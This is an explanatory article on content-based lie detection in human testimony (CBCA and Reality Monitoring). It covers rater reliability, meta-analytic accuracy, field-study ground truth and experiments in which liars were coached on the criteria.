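The method was first used in Spanish courts in 1990, and Boals lists Sweden, the Netherlands, Chile and the United Kingdom among the other countries that permit it. The claim about the United Kingdom is doubtful as a generalization, because Hauch says that courts in adversarial systems, such as the British and American ones, usually do not admit it. In *Salazar v. State* (2004), a Texas appeals court excluded CBCA testimony from an expert who had conceded that scientists in the field did not generally accept the technique and that its potential for error was still great. A Texas court excluded such testimony again in *Winsett v. State* (2017). Boals thinks American courts should admit it, mainly because jurors judge children's honesty poorly without help.

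### Reality Monitoring

Researchers often compare CBCA with Reality Monitoring, a shorter set of criteria that came from laboratory research. In 1981 the psychologists Johnson and Raye proposed that memories of perceived events differ from memories of imagined ones. Perception leaves sensory traces, such as sights, sounds, smells and textures, along with information about place and time. Memories of imagined events tend to carry traces of the thinking that produced them.

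Raters who apply this to testimony treat sensory details, spatial details such as "he stood behind me", and details of order or duration as evidence of truth. They treat cognitive operations, meaning signs of thought and inference, as evidence of invention. Vrij and colleagues give the example "I must have had my coat on, as it was very cold that night", where the speaker infers the coat from the weather instead of recalling it. Cognitive operations are the only criterion in either method that points to invention.

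The cognitive operations criterion also has the most uneven record. Vrij and colleagues list several studies in which liars did not include more cognitive operations than truth tellers. They suspect that this was partly because of the tasks, since participants in some of these studies described what other people did in a film and had little occasion to mention their own reasoning. In another study, where participants described an event they had been personally involved in, liars did include more cognitive operations than truth tellers.

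Applying memory research to lie detection is also questionable. Johnson and Raye dealt with differences among a person's own memories. To detect lies, a rater has to assume that an "imagined" memory corresponds to a deceptive account. But a liar who moves a real dinner from last week to last night would still have genuine sights and sounds to report.

### Coding two statements

In a hypothetical example, Anna and Ben each report that their laptop bag was stolen on a train. Anna is telling the truth, but Ben still has his bag and wants the insurance money.

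> **Anna:** It was Tuesday, because I'd come straight from the dentist and half my face was numb. The bag was on the window seat. A man asked if this was the Leeds train, and I said, "No, Leeds is platform four," but it came out as mush and he laughed. Then the doors jammed on a pushchair and everybody looked round, and when I turned back the bag was gone. He had a green jacket. No, the jacket was grey and the rucksack was green. I can't remember if he got off before the doors closed. I shouldn't have left it on the seat.

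> **Ben:** On Tuesday evening I was on the train home with my laptop bag next to me. A tall man in dark clothes came up and started talking to me. While I was answering, he grabbed the bag and ran off the train. I was shocked. He must have been looking for someone with a laptop, because he went straight for it. I reported it as soon as I got home.

A rater using the scale from 0 to 2 might score them as follows. Criteria that neither account contains are left out, as is criterion 19, which most studies drop when the topic isn't sexual abuse.

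| Criterion | Anna | Ben | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 2 | 2 | Both accounts make sense |
| Unstructured production | 1 | 0 | Anna goes back to the man's clothes after the theft |
| Quantity of details | 2 | 1 | Ben gives only a basic description |
| Contextual embedding | 2 | 1 | Dentist; journey home |
| Descriptions of interactions | 2 | 1 | Question, reply and laugh; talk and grab |
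| Reproduction of conversation | 1 | 0 | "No, Leeds is platform four" |
| Unexpected complications | 1 | 0 | The pushchair |
| Unusual details | 1 | 0 | The numb face |
| Subjective mental state | 0 | 1 | "I was shocked" |
| Perpetrator's mental state | 0 | 1 | What the thief was looking for |
| Spontaneous corrections | 1 | 0 | The jacket |
| Admitting lack of memory | 1 | 0 | Whether he got off |
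| Self-deprecation | 1 | 0 | Leaving the bag on the seat |
| Total | 15 | 7 | |

The example was written to make the gap wide. An honest passenger in a hurry could easily have given Ben's account, and a practised liar could have given Anna's.

Even here, the rater has to make debatable choices. Anna's numb face is unusual, but it could also count as superfluous because it has nothing to do with the theft. Boals mentions a coding rule that helps. A detail is unlikely to count as superfluous if it already meets another of criteria 4 to 18.

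Ben's guess about the thief counts in his favor in CBCA, because he attributes a motive to the thief, but it counts against him in Reality Monitoring, where it is a cognitive operation. The same Reality Monitoring criterion can count against Anna. She works out that it was Tuesday from her trip to the dentist, which a strict rater would mark as an inference, although in CBCA the same clause counts in her favor because it ties the theft to the rest of her day.

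### How well coders agree

If two trained raters score the same transcript differently, at least one score is partly noise. *Can credibility criteria be assessed reliably?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2017) combined 82 tests of agreement between raters and found agreement acceptable for most criteria, except when studies measured it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Hauch's thesis contains an earlier version of the analysis, with figures for each criterion.

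Average agreement between raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.86 across the criteria, measured by Pearson's correlation, where 1 means that two raters' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Agreement was highest for reproduced conversation, as one might expect, since quotations are easy to recognise. It was 0.78 for admitted lack of memory, 0.73 for quantity of details, 0.64 for unexpected complications, 0.60 for spontaneous corrections and 0.52 for superfluous details. It was lowest for unstructured production, probably because raters must decide whether an account is both jumbled and coherent.

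The studies behind these averages differed widely, with correlations for quantity of details ranging from −0.65 to 0.99. Agreement on most criteria was higher in field studies and in studies of significant personal experiences than in laboratory experiments. The median length of rater training was almost nine hours in the 30 studies that reported it.

Percentage agreement, another common measure, makes the raters look better than they are when a criterion is rare. Suppose that two raters code 100 transcripts, each finds a misunderstood detail in five of them, and they agree on only one of those five. They also agree that 91 transcripts contain no such detail, so their overall agreement is 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

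κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. In Hauch's data, kappa averaged 0.45 across the criteria, which is moderate by a common rule of thumb. Kappa is biased too, as it tends to be low for very rare or very common criteria, so the true reliability probably lies between the two measures.

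Raters agree more on total scores, with a correlation of 0.90, but Hauch warns against relying on them. If one rater found criteria 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in a statement and another found 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, both would report a total of five despite disagreeing on all ten criteria.

Disagreement between raters also limits how well the criteria can separate true accounts from false ones, because noise widens the spread of scores within each group and so shrinks Hedges' g. If a correlation of r between raters reflects their reliability within each group, a single rater's scores give a g of roughly √r times its noise-free value. A criterion with a noise-free g of 1 would have a g of 0.93 at the agreement found for reproduced conversation, 0.77 at the agreement for spontaneous corrections, and 0.68 at the agreement for unstructured production. Averaging two raters' scores recovers part of the loss.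 For spontaneous corrections, it would raise reliability from 0.60 to 0.75 and g from 0.77 to 0.87.

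## How well do the criteria separate true from invented human accounts?

People who judge statements without any method are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) cites this figure, from a 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo, as the rule of thumb for newer methods to beat. The best-known estimate of the credibility criteria's accuracy is higher, at about 70%, or about 64% after a correction for bias in the research. But results vary so much between studies that neither estimate reliably predicts how accurate the criteria will be in a new setting.

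### The main meta-analyses

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one common design, some participants take part in a staged event while others only receive a description of it, and both groups then tell an interviewer that they were there. In another, participants describe a real experience or invent one. Raters score the transcripts, and a meta-analysis averages the results of many such studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

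Amado, Arce and Fariña (2015) combined 20 studies of CBCA with children and found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations in favour of true accounts. By the formulas introduced earlier, that is an accuracy of 65% and an AUROC of 0.71. *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* (Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues, 2016) combined 56 English- and German-language studies of children and adults that used either CBCA or Reality Monitoring. The average effect was g = 1.03 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.27), which corresponds to an accuracy of 69.7% and an AUROC of about 0.77. Reality Monitoring did slightly better than CBCA (1.26 against 0.97), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

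The 69.7% figure assumes a cut-off that makes both kinds of error equally common. Moving the cut-off to reduce one kind of error can greatly increase the other. With g = 1.03, a psychologist who wants to flag 95% of invented accounts must also flag 73% of true ones. If the psychologist accepts false alarms on only 1% of true accounts, the criteria catch fewer than 10% of invented ones.

The estimate later changed slightly because one study had entered the analysis twice. Wolf and Steller had published it as a book chapter in 1997, and the same data appeared in an unpublished 1993 thesis by Scheinberger. In this study, 15 women described giving birth, and another 15 made up a birth after preparing for a week with brochures from gynaecologists' practices. Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues (2019) removed the thesis in their correction to *Validity of content-based techniques to distinguish true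 and fabricated statements*. This left 55 studies and g = 0.98, which corresponds to an accuracy of 69% and an AUROC of 0.76. Unpublished studies had seemed to show effects about twice as large as published ones, but that difference vanished once the duplicate was removed.

### Why the studies disagree

The interval from 0.78 to 1.27 describes only the average. Individual studies ranged from about −0.25, where invented accounts scored slightly higher than true ones, to about 3.7. Some of this spread is sampling error, since a study with 60 participants gives a noisy estimate. The share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain, called I², was 92% in the 2016 analysis.

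The published figures imply that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.9. If true effects follow a bell curve, the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.8 to 2.9. At the bottom of that range, invented accounts would tend to score higher on the criteria than true ones, and at the top the criteria would be right more than 90% of the time.

One large source of disagreement is how researchers combined the scores into a single result. In 27 studies they compared unweighted totals, and the average effect size was 0.51, which corresponds to an accuracy of only 60%. In 23 others they used discriminant analysis, which looks for the weights that best separate the true accounts in a sample from the invented ones, and the average was 1.70, or 80%. In the remaining six studies, a person applied the criteria and judged whether the account was true,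 with an average effect size of 1.09.

The figure of 1.70 is probably inflated. A discriminant function fits its weights to one set of statements, including features that occur there by chance, so it usually performs better on those statements than on new ones. Only three of the 23 studies corrected for this. Their average was 1.19, compared with 1.78 for the others, although with so few studies the difference could also be due to chance.

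The problem was severe in the birth study, where Wolf and Steller had 18 criteria and only 30 statements, and their function sorted all 30 correctly. In the meta-analysis, this perfect score became a g of 3.66, the largest of all, while the average effect of the individual criteria in the same data was 1.22. Sporer had more statements in a 1998 study of 72 officer trainees in Scotland. Half had been on an overnight military exercise, and the other half had to make up an account of it. His function classified 82% of the accounts correctly, but only 72% when he tested it on accounts he had not used to set the weights.

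It may seem strange that plain totals do so poorly when they combine up to 19 signs of truth. Most of the signs are weak, however. In a second meta-analysis, of adults' accounts, Amado and colleagues found an average effect of 0.25 per criterion. The criteria also overlap, because a speaker who gives many details is more likely to mention a conversation or a complication too. Suppose that each of k criteria has an effect of d, and that scores on any two of them correlate at ρ within the true and the invented accounts. Adding them up multiplies the gap between the groups by k, but it also widens the spread within each group. The effect of the total is

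d(total) = d√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If each of 19 criteria separated true from invented accounts with d = 0.25, and the criteria were uncorrelated, their total score would reach d = 1.09. In Sporer's Scottish data, the average correlation between criteria was 0.13. That small correlation lowers the total's d to 0.60, close to the 0.51 that Oberlader and colleagues found.

They also found larger effects in studies that used all 19 CBCA criteria than in studies that used only some of them (1.54 against 0.70). More criteria should help, according to the formula above, but the type of event probably matters too. Researchers often drop criteria that can't occur in accounts of a given event, such as pardoning the perpetrator when there isn't one. Someone who has given birth also has far more to recall than someone who has lost a wallet, and more that an outsider would get wrong.

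### Correcting for missing studies

Average effects come out too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Oberlader and colleagues checked for this with trim and fill, a method that looks for signs that small, unsuccessful studies are missing and adds estimated results for them. One version of the method found no missing studies, while the other added 14 and lowered g to 0.58. The team regards 0.58 as a lower limit, partly because they had already tracked down unpublished work.

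Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues (2021) re-examined the question with 71 studies in *Validity of content‐based techniques for credibility assessment*. In the meantime, simulations had shown that meta-analyses of a biased literature can report an effect that doesn't exist, and in some conditions always do. The team tried several corrections for bias, and only one performed well under conditions they had specified in advance. With that correction, CBCA and Reality Monitoring still separated true from invented accounts, but a third technique, Scientific Content Analysis, did not.

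Brennen and Magnussen give a corrected estimate of g = 0.74, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.06. This interval corresponds to accuracies of 58% to 70%, so the familiar 70% figure is now at the top of the plausible range for average accuracy.

| Estimate | Hedges' g | Accuracy, equal groups | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 20 studies (2015) | 0.79 | 65% | 0.71 |
| Children and adults, 56 studies (2016) | 1.03 | 70% | 0.77 |
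| The same without the duplicate, 55 studies | 0.98 | 69% | 0.76 |
| The 56 studies plus 14 imaginary ones | 0.58 | 61% | 0.66 |
| Plain totals only, 27 of the 56 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.64 |
| Discriminant functions only, 23 of the 56 | 1.70 | 80% | 0.89 |
| Bias-corrected, from 71 studies (2021) | 0.74 | 64% | 0.70 |

Amado and colleagues report the 2015 figure as δ, which is close enough to g for this comparison. The best single estimate is 0.74, because it is based on the most studies and a correction that passed a test. For a rater who simply adds up scores, 0.51 is more accurate.

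### Ground truth in real cases

People who lie in laboratory studies have little at stake, and researchers can't ethically stage anything like sexual abuse. Field studies avoid both problems by using statements from real cases, but someone then has to establish which accusations were true (the ground truth). A fair test requires evidence of the ground truth that doesn't depend on the statement.

Craig and colleagues pointed out in 1999 that a suspect's confession may not be independent evidence that an accusation is true, because a guilty suspect has more reason to confess when the accusation is detailed. Suppose a sample contains 100 true statements, of which 50 are rich in the criteria and 50 are poor. If 60% of suspects confess when the statement is rich and 20% when it is poor, the group confirmed by confession will contain 30 rich statements and 10 poor ones, and the unconfirmed group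 will contain 20 rich and 40 poor. Rich statements then make up 75% of the confirmed group and 33% of the unconfirmed group, so the criteria appear to detect truth even though every statement in the sample is true.

Court verdicts have the same weakness. Iffland, Volz and Gubi-Kelm (2024), in *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods*, note that judges who appoint a psychologist usually base their verdict on the psychologist's opinion, which may rely on CBCA. If it does, a study that tests CBCA against the verdict is partly comparing CBCA with its own result.

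This circularity could have a very large effect. In 138 evaluations by forensic experts in Munich, the statements that the experts judged credible met 10.0 criteria on average, and the others met 2.5. This difference (g = 3.45) shows that the experts relied on the criteria, but it is not evidence that they judged correctly.

Researchers can also err in the other direction by classing true cases as doubtful, because many true cases of abuse leave no medical evidence and have no witness. This mistake would make the two groups look more alike than they should.

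Only 12 of 36 known field studies are methodologically sound by strict standards, and six of them deal with child sexual abuse. Akehurst and colleagues (2011) started with 176 cases from English police records and kept 31. They accepted an accusation as true only if it met at least three of five conditions, and at least one of these had to be medical evidence, a videotape of the event or corroboration by another victim or witness. Their rules for false accusations were similarly demanding. Total CBCA scores separated the 21 true statements from the 10 false ones with g = 0.85.

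Lamb and colleagues (1997) had raters judge the plausibility of Israeli cases from physical evidence, witnesses and other facts, without seeing the CBCA scores, and the result was 0.82. In Geneva, Welle and colleagues (2016) scored 60 statements and found a g of 0.67. The AUROCs for their three raters were 0.63, 0.67 and 0.68.

An Italian study by Roma and colleagues (2011) found a much larger effect, 2.66. To exclude doubtful cases, the researchers kept only those in which the verdict agreed with the opinion of three experts who had reviewed the other evidence. The children in the confirmed cases were 1.4 years older on average, which alone could have raised their scores.

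Across the six abuse studies, the average effect for the total score is 1.08, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.75. The Italian study raises this average considerably, since four of the other five have effects between 0.59 and 0.85. The average is 1.03 for the remaining six sound studies, which compared true and invented accounts of events such as births, traffic accidents and driving tests. These results give some reason to think that the criteria work outside sexual abuse cases, but none of these other types of event was covered by more than two studies.

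The better field studies also cast doubt on some striking earlier results. In the children's meta-analysis, Amado and colleagues reported that 97% of true statements in field studies met more criteria than invented ones, compared with 65% in the laboratory. Circular ground truth probably explains part of the 97% figure, which would be remarkable for any psychological measure. Real accusations may well also be easier to tell apart, because the events are more memorable and the stakes are higher.

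Iffland and colleagues suggest using virtual reality to resolve this dilemma. Researchers would know exactly what a participant had seen and heard in the headset, and the experience could be frightening enough to leave a vivid memory. As of 2024, they knew of no forensic study that had used virtual scenarios and CBCA to compare experienced and fabricated accounts.

### Software and the proposed ceiling

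In a meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues of 3,653 automated detection models from 97 datasets, the pooled accuracy was 74.4% when true and deceptive statements were equally common, with an interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. Few of these models apply a checklist as a psychologist would. Some count types of words, and others convert the text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The task is often different too. Of the 289 reports in the underlying review, 41.5% used fake reviews and only 15.9% used accounts of past experiences.

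The models were less accurate on unfamiliar data. Their predicted accuracy was 81.1% on held-back parts of the dataset that supplied their training examples and 76.4% on a different dataset. Both figures average over studies with unequal numbers of true and deceptive statements, which helps explain why they are above 74.4%. Researchers tested only about 24% of the models on independent data.

The evidence for which statements were true was also weak. Of the 289 reports, 36 (12.46%) used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, for example because participants described a video. In the largest group (38%), researchers told people to lie or be honest and assumed that they had complied. Another 26% inferred which statements were true from indirect signs, such as other people's impressions of who was lying. Predicted accuracy was 5.7 percentage points higher when researchers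 assumed people had followed instructions than when they could verify the statements. Loconte and colleagues think this may be because the instructions separate truth from deception too neatly.

They compare their 74.4% with the 70% usually given for CBCA and Reality Monitoring, and with 71% for interviews designed to make lying mentally harder. Because such different approaches reach similar accuracy, they suggest that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70–75%, and that current research practices are unlikely to raise it. More advanced computing has made little difference, with a predicted accuracy of 78.7% for large language models and 79.9% for simpler statistical models.

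The agreement between such different methods is striking, but "ceiling" is a strong word for it. An average shows how well methods usually do, and the best possible accuracy may be well above that. The 70% for content analysis is also based on the uncorrected g of 1.03, and correcting for bias would lower it to 64%. The evidence on language models comes from 12 reports, and the examples that Loconte and colleagues name, GPT-4.5, FLAN-T5 and Llama-2, are all much weaker than the models of late 2026. Still, no approach in the comparison has averaged more than about 75% from words alone, so if a new detector is expected to do better, it is important to test it on data from a different source.

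### From group averages to a single account

Even if the criteria work well on average, it is hard to judge a single witness with them. A rater in an experiment reads many statements and can learn what counts as detailed in that set. Brennen and Magnussen compare an investigator, who has no such set, to someone handed a single piece of string and asked whether it is long. They suspect that this learning makes experiments overstate accuracy, and they propose looking only at each rater's first decision.

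CBCA still has no validated fixed cut-off, and its advocates prefer to judge each statement against the speaker's age and abilities. That comparison depends on the expert's judgement because no norms exist for the quality of statement to expect from a person of a given ability. Oberlader and colleagues acknowledge this lack of norms and recommend developing decision rules from large samples of true and fabricated statements.

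No single cut-off score suits all ages, because older children score higher. In Craig and colleagues' study of 48 abuse allegations from Utah, children aged 10 to 16 outscored those aged 3 to 9 by 1.11 standard deviations, regardless of whether the case was confirmed. The gap between confirmed and doubtful cases was only 0.59. A cut-off that suits teenagers would reject many honest accounts from young children. The criteria still work for adults, since the 2016 meta-analysis found similar effects for children (0.90) and adults (1.12). Verbal and social skills cause a similar problem, because an articulate liar can produce a better account than an honest witness who struggles to speak.

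Another weakness is that nearly all the criteria are signs of truth. A rater who looks for them will usually find some and may become too trusting, which is a problem when the aim is to catch false accounts. One of the raters in Sporer's Scottish study had read about CBCA and had a short training session. She judged 92% of the true accounts correctly but only 28% of the invented ones. Two untrained raters judged 75% of the true accounts and 42% of the invented ones correctly, so their overall accuracy was almost the same as hers. In Geneva, Welle's experienced raters recognised 80% to 90% of the confirmed accounts but rejected only 40% to 55% of the unconfirmed ones, although some of the unconfirmed accounts may have been true.

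The criteria may also work less well on lies embedded in a true story. If Ben, in the earlier example, really took the train and invented only the theft, most of his details would be genuine, and a score for the whole statement would mainly measure the true part. According to Loconte and colleagues, real-life lies mostly take such subtler forms, yet 64% of the reports they reviewed dealt with fabrication. Even people told to invent an account often borrow material for it. In a study of driving tests by Schubert (1999), only 32% of participants said they had made up their false account freely. The others said they had drawn on the experiences of friends and relatives or on the media.

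The evidence that embedded lies, which are built on a real experience, are harder to detect than outright inventions is weak. Oberlader and colleagues predicted this result, but the average effect was 1.29 in the eight studies of embedded lies and 0.89 for outright inventions, and the difference was not statistically significant. The embedded lies usually altered or concealed a substantial part of an event, so these studies don't show how well the criteria would detect one false sentence in a long, otherwise accurate account.

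Oberlader and colleagues excluded studies of suggested memories, so there is no comparable estimate for honest mistakes, which the theory behind the criteria doesn't cover. The field studies may still have included some suggested memories, because nobody could rule out that a child had been influenced.

### Is 70% good enough?

Brennen and Magnussen think the criteria are far too inaccurate for use in court, even before considering liars who have learned what the raters look for. They argue that groups can differ by a statistically reliable amount and still overlap heavily, and that even a method with 80% accuracy would have few uses in police work. They also cite a 2019 analysis by Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere, who objected that researchers confuse the best statistical separation that CBCA scores allow with what human judges achieve. Kleinberg and colleagues' best guess was that this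 confusion inflates accuracy by 12 percentage points, which would bring 70% down to 58%.

That last figure should not simply replace the others. The bias correction and Kleinberg's objection may partly account for the same inflation, so subtracting both would count some of it twice. The six studies with human verdicts in the 2016 meta-analysis had an average effect of 1.09, or about 71% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with 58%. But six studies is a small sample, and the results from Scotland show that a rater who uses the criteria can do barely better than one who doesn't.

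Defenders of CBCA mainly reply that a court must decide somehow. When a child accuses an adult and there is no other evidence, the alternative to CBCA is a judge's intuition, which is barely better than chance. Oberlader and colleagues add that courts accept eyewitness identification, for which a meta-analysis of face recognition found a comparable effect of 0.82. They also note that CBCA is only one part of Statement Validity Assessment.

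The comparison with eyewitnesses is a poor argument because, as Brennen and Magnussen point out, mistaken identification is a well-known cause of wrongful convictions. The appeal to the wider assessment is more reasonable, but Oberlader and colleagues know of no study that measures how much the rest of the procedure adds. By 2021 they had become less positive about the method. Iffland and colleagues quote their later meta-analysis as concluding that "CBCA works more or less well".

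The strongest argument for using the criteria is necessity, which applies only when no better evidence is available. Where independent evidence exists, Brennen and Magnussen recommend the Strategic Use of Evidence technique, in which the interviewer lets the suspect give a free account before gradually revealing what investigators know. In experiments, participants who had committed a mock crime contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and a meta-analysis found that disclosing the evidence late made this difference much larger (g = 1.72). Innocent people sometimes contradict the evidence too, so an inconsistency is a reason to investigate further, but unlike a low CBCA score, it identifies a particular claim that investigators can check.

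## What happens when the liar knows the criteria?

Participants in laboratory studies usually don't know what the raters will score, but the criteria are published, so a real liar could look them up. In experiments between 2000 and 2006, researchers taught liars some of the criteria, and their accounts then scored nearly or about as high as honest ones. In three experiments published in 2020 and 2022, liars only read about a related set of cues, and the researchers detected no change in their accounts.

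### The first experiments

In 2000, Vrij, Kneller and Mann divided 45 participants into three groups. The first group watched a video and described it truthfully. The second had not seen the video but described it as if they had, using a rough outline of its content. The third did the same after learning about CBCA. These informed liars scored significantly higher than the uninformed ones and about as high as the truth tellers. A British CBCA expert who read the statements judged most of the informed liars truthful.

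With an average of 15 people per group, the experiment could show that informing liars about the criteria raised their scores, but not that it raised them to the level of truth tellers' scores. If informed liars had really scored 0.7 standard deviations below truth tellers, an experiment of this size would have missed the difference about half the time.

*Will the truth come out?* (Vrij, Akehurst and colleagues, 2002) tested undergraduates and children as young as five, using a staged event instead of a video. Truth tellers scored higher on CBCA than liars only when the liars knew nothing about it.

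### The blackboard experiment

Vrij and colleagues repeated the staged event in 2004 with 180 participants: children aged 6–8, 11–12 and 14–15, and undergraduates. The truth tellers played Connect 4 with the experimenter. During the game, someone came in, wiped mathematical formulas off the blackboard and left. The liars saw none of this. The experimenter told them she had wiped the board herself and asked them to say that a visitor had done it during a game of Connect 4. In another version, for the three older groups, the interviewer accused the participants of wiping the board, and the liars really had done it. A second woman, who did not know who was lying, then interviewed everyone. Undergraduates could earn £5 by convincing her, older children £2 and the youngest a present.

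Before the interview, the experimenter told all participants that a detailed account would be more convincing. Half of them got no further advice, which the researchers call light coaching. The other half got heavy coaching, which covered eight of the 15 criteria that the raters would score. The experimenter advised these participants to:

- include as many details as possible, such as the visitor's clothes
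- describe how people reacted to one another
- report what people said
- mention something unexpected, such as dropping game pieces on the floor
- describe their own feelings
- describe the feelings of the person who wiped the board
- admit to having forgotten small things
- correct themselves if they made a mistake.

After hearing the first six points, participants practised their story, and the experimenter asked about anything they had left out. The training took less than ten minutes. Truth tellers got the same advice but applied it to what had really happened. The youngest children learned only the first three points, because some young children in the 2002 study had not understood the full instructions.

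Under light coaching, truth tellers met 6.50 criteria on average and liars 5.80. That gap is half a standard deviation, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%. Under heavy coaching, the difference was not significant. The published article doesn't give the averages for heavy coaching, but its other figures imply about 6.95 for truth tellers and 6.6 for liars, so the gap fell from 0.70 to roughly 0.35.

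Liars have more reason than honest people to study the criteria, so a rater in a real case might face a coached liar and an uncoached truth teller. The researchers did not compare heavily coached liars with lightly coached truth tellers, but by the estimates above, the liars scored slightly higher, at about 6.6 compared with 6.50. A rater using CBCA totals to tell those two groups apart would do no better than guessing.

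Even so, the liars used only part of what they had learned. Raters gave one point for each criterion they found, so the eight criteria could add up to eight points, yet heavy coaching raised the liars' average by only about 0.8. Some of the eight would have appeared in their accounts anyway. But the liars averaged 6.6 across all 15 criteria, so many of them left out things they had rehearsed minutes earlier.

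Heavy coaching raised average scores in the three older groups, by 1.31 points at ages 11–12 and by just under 0.8 in the other two. These averages combine liars and truth tellers. The 6–8-year-olds scored 5.29 with light coaching and 5.31 with heavy coaching. Vrij and colleagues conclude that young children are difficult but not impossible to coach, since longer training might have worked.

Some liars also score well without training. Among liars, CBCA scores correlated negatively with social anxiety (−0.39) and positively with social adroitness, a measure of skill at manipulating others (0.29). Among truth tellers, scores had almost no correlation with anxiety (−0.02).

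### Did coaching remove the gap?

In the blackboard experiment, the gap was significant under light coaching and not under heavy coaching, but this doesn't establish that coaching changed the gap. Under heavy coaching the gap was smaller and the data were noisier, and either can make a gap miss the threshold for significance. Finding out whether coaching changed the gap requires a direct test of the difference between the two gaps, which statisticians call an interaction.

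Vrij and colleagues ran that test and the interaction was not significant, with F = 0.82 where a significant result would have needed about 3.9. A rough calculation from the published figures shows why. The gap was 0.70 points under light coaching, with a standard error of about 0.30, and about 0.35 points under heavy coaching, with a standard error of about 0.37. The difference between them is 0.35, and its standard error is

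√(0.30² + 0.37²) ≈ 0.48.

The 95% interval for the reduction therefore runs from about −0.6 to 1.3. A negative reduction would mean that coaching made truth tellers and liars easier to tell apart. A reduction of 0.70, which is well inside the interval, would mean that coaching closed the gap between them completely.

The experiment was too small to show whether coaching removed the gap. Even if coaching had removed it entirely, a study of this size would have found a significant interaction only about 30% of the time.

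The evidence that coaching works is stronger when the experiments are taken together. In 2000, informed liars scored significantly higher than uninformed ones, and in 2004, heavily coached participants scored significantly higher than lightly coached ones. The 2004 study may have understated the effect because it had no uncoached group, and even the lightly coached liars knew that detail was convincing. A short lesson fairly clearly raises liars' CBCA scores, but it is uncertain how much of the original gap between liars and truth-tellers remains.

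### Scoring the same accounts for Reality Monitoring

Other raters scored the blackboard interviews for Reality Monitoring, giving one point each for visual, auditory, spatial and temporal detail and one for the absence of cognitive operations. Under light coaching, truth tellers averaged 3.95 and liars 2.65. Under heavy coaching, the averages were 3.60 and 2.95. Heavy coaching halved the gap, from about 1.5 standard deviations to 0.7, and this time the interaction was significant. The smaller gap lowers the expected accuracy from 77% to 64%.

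Reality Monitoring did better than CBCA under both kinds of coaching, but the participants had prepared for a different test. Nobody had told them that inferences such as "I presume they knew each other" would count against them. Undergraduate liars made 1.55 of these on average, compared with 0.24 for undergraduate truth tellers. A liar who knew about this criterion could try to leave such remarks out. The experiment shows that Reality Monitoring still works to some extent on liars coached in CBCA, but it did not test liars coached in Reality Monitoring.

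The truth tellers' drop from 3.95 to 3.60 is odd, since coaching was supposed to make accounts richer. The advice may have caused the drop. An honest participant who follows the instruction to describe the visitor's feelings has to guess at them, and a rater could count the guess as a cognitive operation. If so, coaching can harm honest people when the investigator uses a different checklist from the one used for coaching.

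In *Deceptive Responses* (2006), Caso, Vrij and colleagues taught some of 128 Italian students about verbal and nonverbal signs of deception, then asked all of them to lie or tell the truth about whether they had a certain object. The students adapted what they said to the criteria, but the liars could not adapt their movements. Caso and colleagues suggest that people are more aware of their words and more practised at choosing them. CBCA raters work from a transcript, so they see only the words, which speakers control better than their movements.

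### Liars who read about the cues

Fourteen years later, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficacy of Using Countermeasures in a Model Statement Interview*, expected to find the same weakness in a newer set of cues. Complications, which make a situation harder for the speaker, are a sign of truth. They resemble CBCA's unexpected complications but needn't be unexpected, so a flight with a change of planes counts. Common knowledge details, such as seeing the Mona Lisa at the Louvre, are a sign of lying because anyone could supply them. Self-handicapping strategies are excuses for not giving information, and they too are a sign of lying. The three counts give a single score:

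proportion of complications = complications / (complications + common knowledge details + self-handicapping strategies).

CBCA and the newer scheme can score the same words differently. One example of self-handicapping is a traveller who says the trip was almost a year ago and they don't remember many details. A CBCA rater could credit that remark as an admitted lack of memory. A liar who had learned from CBCA to admit gaps might therefore lose points under the newer scheme.

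The participants were 201 students in Lebanon, Mexico and South Korea. Truth tellers described a trip they had taken in the past year, and liars described a trip to a city they had never visited, after researching it online for up to 20 minutes. Half of the participants then read extracts from a research article explaining the three cues. Half read about the Model Statement, a recording of a very detailed account that interviewers play to encourage people to say more. Some read both and some read neither. Everyone described the trip, listened to the Model Statement and described the trip again.

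The researchers found no evidence that liars who had read the material sounded like truth tellers. *The Effect of Using Countermeasures in Interpreter-Absent and Interpreter-Present Interviews* (Vrij, Leal and colleagues, 2022) reports two further experiments meant to give liars a better chance. In the first, with 209 students, the researchers added a plain summary of what a convincing story contains, let participants bring notes, and conducted every interview through an interpreter to give people time to think. In the second, with 221 students, they interviewed people online without notes or the Model Statement, and used an interpreter for only half of them. Reading about the cues had no significant effect on how often liars used them in either experiment.

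The averages are less clear-cut than that verdict. The table leaves out participants who had also read about the Model Statement.

| Experiment and measure | Truth tellers who read nothing | Liars who read nothing | Liars who read about the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, proportion of complications in the second account | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 2022, first experiment, number of complications | 6.65 | 2.04 | 4.04 |
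| 2022, second experiment, number of complications | 3.13 | 2.38 | 3.25 |

In every row, the liars who had read about the cues scored closer to the truth tellers, and in the last row they scored higher than the truth tellers. In the 2020 experiment, liars who had read about both the cues and the Model Statement scored 0.73, leaving a gap of only 0.09 standard deviations.

All of these shifts could be chance. Each group in the first two experiments had only about 20 to 30 people, and the 0.09 has a 95% interval from −0.47 to 0.65. Another reason to doubt the second row is that liars who had read only about the Model Statement, and so knew nothing about complications, averaged 3.60 of them, almost as many as the 4.04 for liars who had read about the cues.

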